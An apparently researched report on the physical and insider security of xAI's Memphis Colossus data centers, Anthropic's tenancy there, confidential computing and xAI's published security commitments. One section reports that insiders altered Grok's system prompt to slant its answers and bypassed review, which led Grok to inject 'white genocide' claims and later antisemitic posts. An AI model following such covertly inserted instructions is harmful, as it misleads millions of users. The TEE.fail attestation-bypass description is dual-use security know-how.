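The suit is more closely linked to xAI's data centers than the case against Li is. xAI said the secrets it was protecting included its methods for cabling, power distribution and cooling. Some of this equipment can be seen from the air or in the 2024 video tour, but detailed specifications and expansion plans cannot. Those details could help a competitor build faster or help a saboteur find the equipment whose failure would stop the most chips. xAI did not allege that anyone had used them for sabotage.

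### Similar cases at Google and OpenAI

Google took much longer to notice a similar case. Its engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence described in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). The material covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

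Ding allegedly copied text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). Prosecutors also accused him of having a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Google began to uncover the scheme in late 2023, about a year and a half after the first uploads, when it learned that he had presented his startup to investors in China.

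A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his acts would benefit the Chinese government. He left the theft verdict in place, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

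xAI's 17 days look quick by this standard, but the cases are not fully comparable. Ding took material over almost a year and disguised how he copied it, whereas Li allegedly took everything in one day, which should be easier to spot. Ding's lawyer argued at trial that thousands of employees could open the documents and that Google had chosen "openness over security". A startup with far fewer employees should find it easier to limit access.

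The badge episode matters for any data center, including the ones in Memphis, because a door log records where a badge was used but not who carried it. Guards or cameras can verify the carrier by matching the person's face to the badge. Staff at xAI's security operations center could make this check, but it is unknown whether they do.

Insiders can also plant recording devices in a building. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding one behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Network monitoring would probably miss a recorder that stores sound on its own memory, so finding one takes a physical search.

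Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that Google can tighten security by limiting where employees' badges work, requiring particular computers for some tasks and having engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms without outside phones or computers. These measures slow people down. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told the newspaper that open working environments would become more constrained. xAI would face the same trade-off between security and speed, in a culture that prizes speed even more than Google's does.

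### Unauthorized changes to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. It is ordinary text, so an employee with the right access can change a model's behavior for millions of people in minutes, without modifying its weights.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering at the time, wrote on X that a new hire from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction after users complained.

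On May 14, 2025, Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to produce a particular answer on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or explain how they bypassed the review.

At the time of the February incident, an xAI employee could apparently publish a change without consulting a colleague. By the May incident, xAI had a review process, but one person could still get around it. Software can enforce two-person review by refusing to publish any version without a second person's recorded approval. Most companies keep an emergency bypass, which should at least alert several people when someone uses it.

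xAI announced three remedies in May. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

On July 8, 2025, within two months of these changes, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI later blamed an update to code that supplied instructions to the X bot, and said the faulty code had been active for 16 hours. It did not describe the update as unauthorized, so the incident does not show that anyone bypassed review again. If two people reviewed the change, they did not prevent the harm. The new monitoring team did not stop it quickly. Publishing prompts was more useful, because outsiders could read a recent instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and see when xAI deleted it. It is unknown whether anyone has bypassed the review of prompts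 since then.

The 2025 incidents did not require access to Colossus, and a person who can edit a prompt cannot necessarily copy weights or open a door. But dangerous actions at the site, such as loading new firmware onto thousands of controllers or giving a contractor access to another hall, should require the same kind of approval as prompt edits. The incidents are a reason to ask whether software enforces that approval or xAI relies on people to request it. They are only weak evidence either way, because different teams probably manage the chatbot and the data centers.

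### Shared conversations in search engines

In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google and other search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. When users pressed a share button, it created a web page whose address they could send to someone. Many presumably expected only the recipient to see the page, and xAI had not warned users that search engines could find it. Some of the conversations contained personal details or uploaded documents, and at least one contained a password.

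The exposure resulted from a failure in the product's design and involved no break-in. xAI's software was designed to publish shared conversations on pages with no password or other access control, and search engines indexed them like any other public page. xAI could have asked search engines to skip the pages by adding one line of code to each. It could also have required a login, made links expire or clearly told users that a shared conversation might become public.

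The controls against insiders would not have helped, since no employee misused any access. The case raises the question of whether anyone at xAI examines a new feature from the user's point of view before release and checks where the data will end up. xAI had reason to check, because OpenAI had dropped a similar feature a few weeks earlier after some ChatGPT conversations appeared in search results. OpenAI did so even though its users had to tick a box to make a chat searchable.

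The pages would have been just as public if xAI had stored them in another company's data center, so the case is not evidence about the security of the locks, servers or networks in Memphis. Reports in 2026 that Grok Build had uploaded customers' entire code repositories to xAI's storage raise a related question about how much data a product collects and whether its users understand that.

### Controls since the merger with SpaceX

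xAI has improved some controls since 2025. It now disables the API keys that GitHub finds in public code, and it has published a dedicated address for security reports. Both help with mistakes and outside researchers, but neither would stop an engineer who deliberately copies files.

Most of the evidence of security hiring concerns physical security. A team that reviews downloads when people resign would be more relevant to a case like Li's. xAI told the court in 2025 that it employs people dedicated to information security, but did not say how many. It is unknown whether the company changed its exit procedure afterwards.

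SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 could have improved xAI's access controls. American export rules restrict who may see technical data about rockets, so SpaceX probably had stricter access procedures than xAI, which was less than three years old. It is not publicly known whether SpaceX has applied them to xAI's engineers and administrators. A merger also creates new risks, because administrators from one company may gain rights over the other's systems and old accounts can survive the reorganization. xAI changed its name twice in 2026, and each change of systems or email addresses would have been a good time to check which accounts still had an owner.

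## Anthropic, other tenants and the Pentagon as users of the site

Until May 2026, the most valuable models that could be stolen from the Memphis site were xAI's own. Since then, xAI has rented much of its computing power to other AI developers, including direct competitors. It now has to protect their models as well as its own, and those developers have to decide how far to trust xAI.

### The agreements with Anthropic

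Anthropic develops the Claude models, which compete with xAI's Grok. On May 6, 2026, the two companies announced that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, SpaceX was to provide the capacity within the month, while xAI continued to work at Colossus 2.

Anthropic soon extended the deal to Colossus 2. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* describes the post in which co-founder Tom Brown announced the extension. On May 20, SpaceX disclosed the price in its share filing, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic would pay a reduced fee in May and June while capacity grew, then $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

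SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 specified that neither side could give notice during the first three months, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). This fits Musk's late-May description of the deal as a 180-day lease.

The terms then changed substantially. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before its own share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes newer figures from the filing.

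| Term | SpaceX's prospectus, June 12 | Anthropic's filing, October 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December |
| Total | About $44 to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 |
| Chips | About 325,000 | Unknown |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
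| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Depending on the exact dates in January and March, the agreements could end between early April and the end of June 2027. Anthropic kept the same terms in an amended filing on November 10, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, which circulated on X that month, the rental would end by mid-2027. Musk said a week later that Anthropic was very likely to stay and might want another 10 gigawatts. The additional 10 gigawatts would be several times SpaceX's entire capacity, and IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that it is not an order.

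Of the June total, 220,000 chips were at Colossus 1 and the other 105,000 or so were presumably at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's list of the Colossus 2 clusters described in SpaceX's share filing adds up to at least 440,000 chips. Anthropic would have had roughly a quarter of Colossus 2 that summer, in addition to all of Colossus 1. The location of the capacity it added by October is unknown.

SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) states that the original deal was meant to provide more capacity for Claude subscribers. If Anthropic followed this plan, the weights of at least some Claude models are in Memphis, and customers' questions pass through the site. It is unknown which models these are and whether Anthropic also trains models there.

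The agreements might answer many questions about security, but SpaceX has not published them. In May, securities regulators asked whether it had considered doing so. SpaceX replied on June 1 that these were ordinary business contracts and that it did not depend on them, because either side could leave and other customers would quickly take the capacity. SpaceX based its decision on disclosure rules and did not cite security.

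### Google, Cursor and Reflection AI

Google's contract with SpaceX is well documented, but its presence in Memphis is not. On June 5, SpaceX disclosed that Google would pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and related equipment, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). SpaceX had until September 30 to deliver them. If it was still late after another month, Google could leave the contract or take fewer chips, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Either side may give 90 days' notice of termination after December 31.

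These accounts do not name a site. Epoch AI's August 12 record of Colossus 2 lists Anthropic, Cursor and xAI as users, but not Google. This is only weak evidence that Google is absent, because Google's full payments were not due to start until October. Since Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, any chips Google has in Memphis are probably at Colossus 2 or in a newer building.

Google's price also gives a rough estimate of how much capacity Anthropic may have added. Google pays about $8,400 per chip each month, while Anthropic's June terms came to about $3,800, partly because many chips at Colossus 1 are older. Anthropic's additional $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 220,000 chips at Google's price or 480,000 at its own June price. Both numbers are large compared with the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 in June, so some of the new capacity may be at other sites.

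Cursor, which makes an AI programming assistant, used Colossus under a partnership before SpaceX bought the company. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that the purchase contributed to SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Cursor is therefore no longer an outside tenant, but source code from its outside customers may pass through the site when the assistant works on it.

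The start-up Reflection AI has also rented computing power from SpaceX, according to 龙 in the Chinese-language news report *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. As with Google, the location is unclear.

### A competitor as landlord

xAI owns the chips that Anthropic rents, so a company that sells Grok has physical control of machines that run Claude. In February 2026 Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". He changed his mind after meeting its leaders, and said in November that they seemed principled. Anthropic cannot base its security on his opinion of it, which changed completely in three months.

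Anthropic had rented from competitors before. It also buys capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it warned investors that the big cloud providers compete with it through their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But those three companies are also investors in Anthropic, and most of its contracts with them cannot be cancelled. They have spent many years isolating customers from each other and from their own staff, while xAI started renting out capacity on this scale within weeks.

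SpaceX has a strong financial reason to protect Anthropic, its tenant. An unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic. If SpaceX were caught copying Claude's weights, it could lose that income and the trust of every other tenant.

The same incentive has less effect on individual employees, who might copy material to sell it or to help Grok. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic named insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats to its models, and warned that spies could apply for jobs with it under false identities. Such spies could also apply to xAI or one of its contractors, whose staff Anthropic does not choose.

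SpaceX confirmed in its prospectus that Anthropic keeps ownership of its content, models and related data, Tesla Mag reports. Ownership gives Anthropic clear legal grounds to sue if somebody takes them, but it does not prevent copying. SpaceX also acknowledged that serving a customer while training its own models creates "operational complexity", because it has to balance the needs of both.

### Who controls what

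Landlords and tenants can divide the work in several ways. In one, known as bare metal, the tenant rents whole servers and installs its own operating system. In another, the landlord runs the operating system and gives the tenant accounts on it. SpaceX's term, "cloud services agreements", could cover either. The following table shows why each part of the arrangement matters and how much about it is public.

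| Control | What the party holding it could do | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Enter the halls, remove disks or attach devices | xAI's site. Who may enter Anthropic's halls is unknown |
| Power and cooling | Slow or stop the machines | A SpaceX subsidiary owns the Southaven power plant. The rules for shutting off a tenant are unknown |
| Network | Cut or divert traffic, measure its volume, and read whatever is not encrypted | SpaceX supplies the equipment. Who configures it is unknown |
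| Management controllers | Restart servers and change their firmware | Unknown |
| Operating system | Read or alter most of what the server processes | Unknown |
| Encryption keys | Read stored weights and customer records | Unknown |
| Logs | See who did what, or hide it | Unknown |

xAI most likely runs the building, power and cooling, while Anthropic manages its own software and keys. That division would be normal for a large tenant with experienced engineers, but it is only a guess. xAI's announcement of the partnership lists the types of chip and does not mention security.

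Management controllers are the hardest part to divide between landlord and tenant. xAI's technicians need them for repairs, but the controllers also give access beneath the tenant's operating system, even if the tenant has locked it down. A tenant renting an entire building could demand sole control and grant xAI access for each repair. If the landlord keeps control, the tenant can still insist on approving firmware changes and receiving its own copy of the logs as they are written.

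The handover of Colossus 1 must also have been a lot of work, because the machines had been running xAI's software since 2024. xAI had to remove its data, and a careful tenant would have replaced the firmware and every password. Cleaning some 25,000 servers within a month would have meant more than 800 a day, which is possible with automated tools but leaves little time to investigate servers that fail a check. The same work will be necessary when Anthropic leaves, and the servers' disks will then hold Claude's weights.

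### Encrypted execution and attestation

Encrypting disks and network connections doesn't protect data while a processor is using it, because the processor normally has to decrypt it first. Anyone who controls the operating system, or the firmware beneath it, may then be able to read the data from memory.

Encrypted execution, which manufacturers sell as confidential computing, closes most of this gap. The main processor encrypts a protected program's memory with a key that never leaves the processor, so even the machine's administrator cannot read that memory. Nvidia extended this protection to AI chips with the H100, which in this mode blocks outside access to its own memory and exchanges only encrypted data with the main processor.

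The tenant still needs to know that the protection is on and that nobody has altered the machine. Remote attestation, which operators can also use to check new servers, provides cryptographic evidence of this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the firmware and security settings.
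3. The tenant sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint together.
5. The tenant checks the signature against the certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number proves that the answer is new and not a recording from before somebody changed the firmware.
6. If everything matches, the tenant's own computers, outside the landlord's control, send the key that decrypts the weights.

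If an xAI administrator loaded altered firmware onto one of Anthropic's servers, the fingerprint would change, the check would fail and the server would not receive the key. An administrator who copied the disks would get only encrypted weights. Controlling the operating system would no longer be enough to read the model.

A landlord could still switch the machines off. It could also learn from power use and network traffic when the tenant is busy, and perhaps whether the tenant is training a model or answering customers. Attestation also does not fix mistakes in the approved software, so an attested machine will run the tenant's program even if it sends weights to the wrong address.

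The landlord's physical access is a more serious problem. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device built from less than $1,000 of parts and placed between a server's main processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected. A remote administrator could not carry out the attack, but a technician with enough time alone in the hall might. Guards, cameras and escorts are therefore still necessary, and at Colossus the landlord presumably provides them.

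These methods also shift some trust to the manufacturers, who hold the keys behind the certificates and write the firmware that takes the measurements. The methods can also slow down the work. On the H100 generation, they suit a model that fits in one eight-chip server better than a training run across thousands of servers, because the fast direct links between servers are hard to protect without losing speed. Colossus 1 contains several generations of chips with different main processors, so support for these methods may vary within the building.

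It is unknown whether Anthropic or any other tenant uses encrypted execution or attestation in Memphis. The chips' support for these features does not mean that anyone has turned them on.

### Does a lab-run site mean fewer parties to trust?

The best security argument for a lab-run site is that the developer has to trust fewer organizations. It depends on three assumptions:

- Every organization that can reach the weights adds some risk of theft or sabotage.
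- A developer that runs its own site lets fewer organizations reach them.
- The developer does the work it takes over about as well as a cloud provider would have.

Moving from a cloud provider to its own site makes a developer's weights safer only if the site adds less risk than the provider did. As an illustration with invented figures, if the developer's own staff and software have a 5 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, and renting adds an independent risk of 2 percent, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9 percent. If the developer builds its own site and runs it less well, so that the site adds 4 percent instead of 2, the total rises to 8.8 percent, even though one fewer organization is involved.

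Before the tenants arrived, the assumption about fewer organizations partly held for xAI's own training. No cloud provider had access to the weights in Memphis, which removed one large organization from the list. Outside guards, building crews, server manufacturers and repair technicians still worked there, and some could get close to the machines, but cloud providers use such firms too. It is much less clear that xAI's security work matched a good provider's, especially during the first build.

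The argument never applied to Anthropic, which runs neither Memphis site. When Anthropic added xAI as a supplier, it had to trust another organization. If Anthropic keeps the same model with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each adds an independent risk of 2 percent a year, the combined annual risk is 5.9 percent. Adding xAI at the same level of risk raises the total to 7.8 percent. Encrypted execution could reduce the risk at each supplier, but a copy at a new location still gives attackers another target.

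Tenants also make security harder for xAI. They need remote access to their machines and network connections into the building, and they may send engineers to the site. At Colossus 2, where xAI trains Grok, an intruder who gets into a tenant's systems could try to reach xAI's, or go from xAI's into a tenant's. xAI therefore has to keep customers' systems separate, as a cloud provider does.

Anthropic's exclusive use of Colossus 1 avoids much of this problem. If no other company has machines in the building, another tenant's mistake cannot affect Anthropic through shared servers, and guards can refuse entry to anyone who isn't there on Anthropic's business. Grok's training has moved to Colossus 2, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, so a break-in at Colossus 1 should also reveal less about xAI's newest models.

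But exclusive use doesn't separate Anthropic from its landlord, only from other tenants. The same xAI staff may look after both sites, and xAI set up its security operations center in Memphis to support all of the company's facilities. Computer networks may also connect the sites. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Those difficulties helped make the building available to rent. Some links may have existed, and Anthropic would want to know whether xAI has cut or restricted them.

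xAI has not said publicly whether it gives large tenants at Colossus 2 separate halls or buildings. According to Epoch AI, a third building was under construction there in June, so xAI may be able to separate them.

Anthropic is also working on an alternative called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centers that other companies run for it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. It would still have to trust those companies, but it could choose ones that do not develop competing models and would have more say over the hardware.

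Until such sites are ready, Anthropic also depends on xAI for uninterrupted computing capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX can give notice from January 2027, before much of Anthropic's longer-term capacity arrives. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. It expects to spend about $46 billion on longer-term capacity from all its other suppliers in the year to September 2027, so it could not easily replace SpaceX within 90 days.

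Musk said in November that he would end the contracts if he felt Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. SpaceX can give notice anyway once the fixed periods are over. Such a business decision may be more likely to disrupt service for Anthropic's customers than an attack on the site.

### The turbine lawsuit and military use of Grok

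Colossus 2 depends on the gas turbines in Southaven because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The NAACP sued over the turbines in April 2026, arguing that together they form a power plant that needs a permit under the Clean Air Act. In May it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which could have stopped turbines before the case was decided.

In June, the US Department of Justice asked the court for permission to join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI on the company's side, and asked it to dismiss the suit. It argued that shutting down the power supply would threaten AI innovation and national security. The government told the court that the Grok model running at Colossus 2 "supports mission-critical operations" (Morales, 2026, *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*).

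The Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer supported this in a sworn declaration, telling the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models then able to support national security applications, Scientific American reports. The Pentagon had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, before the government approvals of Grok.

A sworn statement by a senior official is good evidence that the military uses Grok or wants to, but weaker evidence of how much the military needs it. The government was trying to keep the turbines running, so it had reason to stress Grok's importance, and a list of four models suggests that the other three could do at least some of the same work.

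The filing may still have made Colossus 2 a more attractive target, because it gives foreign intelligence services an official statement that a model at a named site supports American military operations. In a conflict, a foreign government might see an attack on the site or its power supply as a way to weaken those operations. Several tenants also make the site a more valuable target, because a single outage could affect Grok, Claude and perhaps Google's models at once.

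The power plant is large, hard to hide and close to houses. Mississippi regulators counted 46 temporary turbines in May, 60 in June and 69 by July, when the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Krystal Polk, whose family owns a home opposite the plant, told Scientific American that company representatives had repeatedly stopped her relatives near their own property and asked what they were doing there. She and her children now carry tax records to prove that the land is theirs. Her account suggests that staff watch the area outside the fence closely but have had trouble telling neighbors from strangers. This wastes the guards' time and loses the goodwill of people who might otherwise report something suspicious.

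The legal threat to the power supply has eased but remains. On July 30 a Mississippi commission agreed to let 13 turbines run through the end of 2026, beyond their original 12-month limit, and set a timetable for retiring the rest as permanent turbines start up. The newest temporary turbines could stay until July 2027.

xAI has a permit for 41 permanent turbines with a total capacity of about 1,200 megawatts, which environmental groups are challenging. That is more than the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated in August for the computing hardware at Colossus 2, but less than the 1,531 megawatts it projected for early 2027. Neither figure includes cooling. If the site grows as projected, xAI will need additional power from the grid or elsewhere to run it at full load, even if it wins every case.

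Public accounts of the court papers do not make clear where the military's work runs. The government's description of Grok "running at Colossus 2" could mean that computers at the site process military requests, or that xAI trains models there that the military uses elsewhere. Work with classified information normally requires approved rooms, separate networks and staff with security clearances. xAI could meet those requirements by copying a finished model to a government network, so that no classified data would need to enter Memphis.

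If Colossus 2 answers military requests directly, a power outage there would interrupt them within minutes unless another site took over. If the military uses a copy of the model elsewhere, an outage would mainly delay new versions. Sabotage of the training process would be dangerous in both cases, because if somebody secretly altered a model in Memphis, any copy sent to another network would carry the alteration.

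## What xAI has promised about security and who checks it

Large customers such as Anthropic can write security terms into their contracts with xAI, but those contracts are private. Everyone else depends on what xAI publishes about its security and on the few outsiders who check any of it. xAI's main public promise is a short passage in a policy about the dangers of its models, and the company has rewritten it twice since August 2025.

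### The security passage in xAI's framework

In February 2025, xAI published a draft risk management framework, a policy for handling severe risks from AI models (xAI, 2025). The draft applied only to models that were not yet in development. xAI promised an updated version within three months but took about six.

In the finished *Risk Management Framework*, dated August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) claimed that its security standards were good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. The only measures it mentioned were meant to stop others from imitating its models by distillation. It did not explain how it protected the weights themselves.

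The December 30 version, renamed the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2025), repeated the claim and added three controls for model weights. In the current version, which took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) promises to maintain a "Security Goal", a document that identifies the attackers xAI's defenses are designed to stop.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
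| Attackers | "A motivated non-state actor" | The same | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and others xAI can foresee |
| Claim | Security is sufficient to prevent theft | The same | Defenses are designed with these attackers in mind |
| Controls for weights | None named | Encryption, access according to job role, real-time monitoring for unauthorized transfers | The same |
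| Security standards | None named | None named | NIST 800-171 Rev. 3 and SOC 2 Type II |
| Colossus or Memphis | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The June version covers more dangerous attackers, but xAI no longer claims that it can stop any of them. Stopping them is now a goal, which a company can honestly set while it is still years from reaching it. xAI also dropped the section on public transparency and third-party review, where it had said it might give vetted outside testers or government agencies an unredacted version of what it publishes.

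The 2025 claim about non-state actors was hard to reconcile with xAI's own court papers. In its lawsuit against the engineer Xuechen Li, xAI says it discovered on August 11, 2025, that he had copied confidential files. It published the claim nine days later, and the term "non-state actor" normally includes an employee acting for himself. xAI could reply that "critical model information" meant weights and that Li allegedly took source code, but the framework does not define the phrase. The allegations against Li remain unproven.

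The three controls would help in Memphis if xAI uses them there. xAI does not disclose who holds the encryption keys, how many people have a role that lets them copy weights, or whether the monitoring can block a transfer as well as report it.

NIST 800-171 goes further than anything else in the passage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, wrote it for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It includes requirements for locked doors, escorted visitors, staff screening and suppliers, all of which matter at a site with constant construction. But xAI says only that it adopted standards "based on" NIST 800-171, wording that would let it omit parts. NIST also publishes a stricter supplement, 800-172, for systems that well-funded and persistent attackers are likely to target, but xAI does not mention it, although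 the company's security goal covers state-sponsored attackers.

### How the claim compares with RAND's five security levels

The research organization RAND published a scale for the protection of model weights in 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Each of its five levels corresponds to the most capable attacker that a developer could probably withstand:

| Level | Attackers | Approximate effort behind one attack |
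|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

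xAI's 2025 claim would fall at level 2 on RAND's scale if a motivated non-state actor means a lone professional, or at level 3 if it means a criminal syndicate. The goal in the June 2026 version points to level 4 because it includes state-sponsored attackers. It could also mean level 5, which RAND thought no developer could reach at the time without years of work and help from national security agencies. These levels are inferred from xAI's wording. xAI's framework does not use RAND's scale, and nobody has published a test of the Memphis sites against it.

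The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters for Colossus because a state that wanted to steal Grok or Claude could easily afford a $10 million attack. That is less than 0.03 percent of the $35.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 cost to build. An attacker at level 4 can also use methods that few criminals can, such as intercepting equipment in transit or placing an agent in a contractor's crew.

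RAND also recommends specific measures, which would be better evidence than a description of attackers. They include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, sharply reducing how many people can reach them, and physically limiting how fast data can leave. xAI commits in general terms to restricting access, but it gives no numbers and does not mention the other two measures.

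Other developers have committed to protecting model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as their models become more capable. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, has compared the published policies of a dozen companies, including xAI. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found this commitment in each of the first policies METR studied. By contrast, the security passage in xAI's framework applies equally to every model, and xAI promises only to review its security goal at least once a year.

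### Duties in Europe and California

The most direct legal duty on the security of the buildings comes from the European Union's AI Act, which applies to Grok because xAI offers it in the EU. The company placed Grok 4.6 on the EU market on August 12, 2026, and has a representative in Estonia, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Article 55 of the act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure". It makes no exception for infrastructure outside Europe, so the duty probably extends to any hall in Memphis that holds such a model.

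Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. The European Commission lists xAI as a signatory of only the code's safety and security chapter. xAI declined to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. When it signed the safety and security chapter, it said that other parts of the act and the code would harm innovation.

The chapter is far more specific than xAI's framework. Signatories set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. They encrypt unreleased weights and keep a register of every device and place where they store them. They limit physical access to data centers to people who need it, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorized people and devices. A signatory may substitute other measures if they achieve the same purpose. It must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning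 of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights.

xAI rewrote its framework to fit this chapter, which it cites twice in the June 2026 version. "Security Goal" is the code's term, and the steps for identifying, analyzing and accepting risks follow the code's order. METR (2025) had published a free example of such a framework the previous August, so the structure was easy to copy. The register and the inspections are harder to produce, and xAI does not mention either. A developer may describe them in confidential documents for the AI Office, so their absence from the public version is not a sign that xAI lacks them.

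The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, about a month after the new version took effect. It can demand documents, test a model and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. These powers are designed for checking models and documents, and there is no indication that European officials will inspect Colossus in person.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or moving unreleased weights. This covers the weights of a model still in training at Colossus 2. xAI states in the December 2025 version of its framework that it complies with the law. The law probably prompted xAI to add the three new controls, which appeared two days before it took effect.

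SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer that accurately described weak protection would meet the publication requirement. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer follows its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days. xAI does not explain in the June 2026 version why it removed the claim about non-state actors, though it may have done so elsewhere.

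The two laws differ most in what xAI must report after a theft. In California, the theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If somebody copied an unreleased Grok model in Memphis and nobody was hurt, xAI would not have to tell the state under that part of the law, but as a signatory of the European code, it would have to tell the AI Office within five days.

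### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, xAI signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

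It could still lead to the first outside audit of xAI that the public knows about in advance. Its value for Memphis depends partly on whether the auditor has to examine data centers, since an auditor could review safety procedures entirely from an office in California. It also depends on who chooses the auditor and whether any findings become public. These terms are not clear from press accounts.

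The accord is easy to confuse with another voluntary program, a framework for testing the cybersecurity risk of frontier models. In early August, Fortune (2026) reported that the framework was finished and that the White House was meeting AI companies about it. Such tests examine how well a model can attack other people's computers, not how well its developer protects its own.

### Who can look inside

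Several outsiders check some part of xAI's security, but nobody outside the company is publicly known to have assessed the Memphis buildings as a whole. In the table, "in scope" means the check would include the doors, halls and machines in those buildings.

| Check | Who does it | What they can see | Memphis in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm that xAI pays | Procedures, records and samples over several months | Unknown |
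| Bug bounty | Independent researchers | Mostly what anyone can reach over the internet | Probably not |
| Pentagon supplier certification | The company, an approved assessor or the Pentagon, depending on the level | Systems that hold certain government information | Only if such information is there |
| Federal approval of Grok | Assessors and government agencies | The version that agencies use | Unknown |
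| European AI Office | EU officials | Documents on request, and the model | Covered by the duty, but no known inspection |
| White House accord | An external auditor | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public ratings | Research and advocacy groups | Mainly published policies | No |

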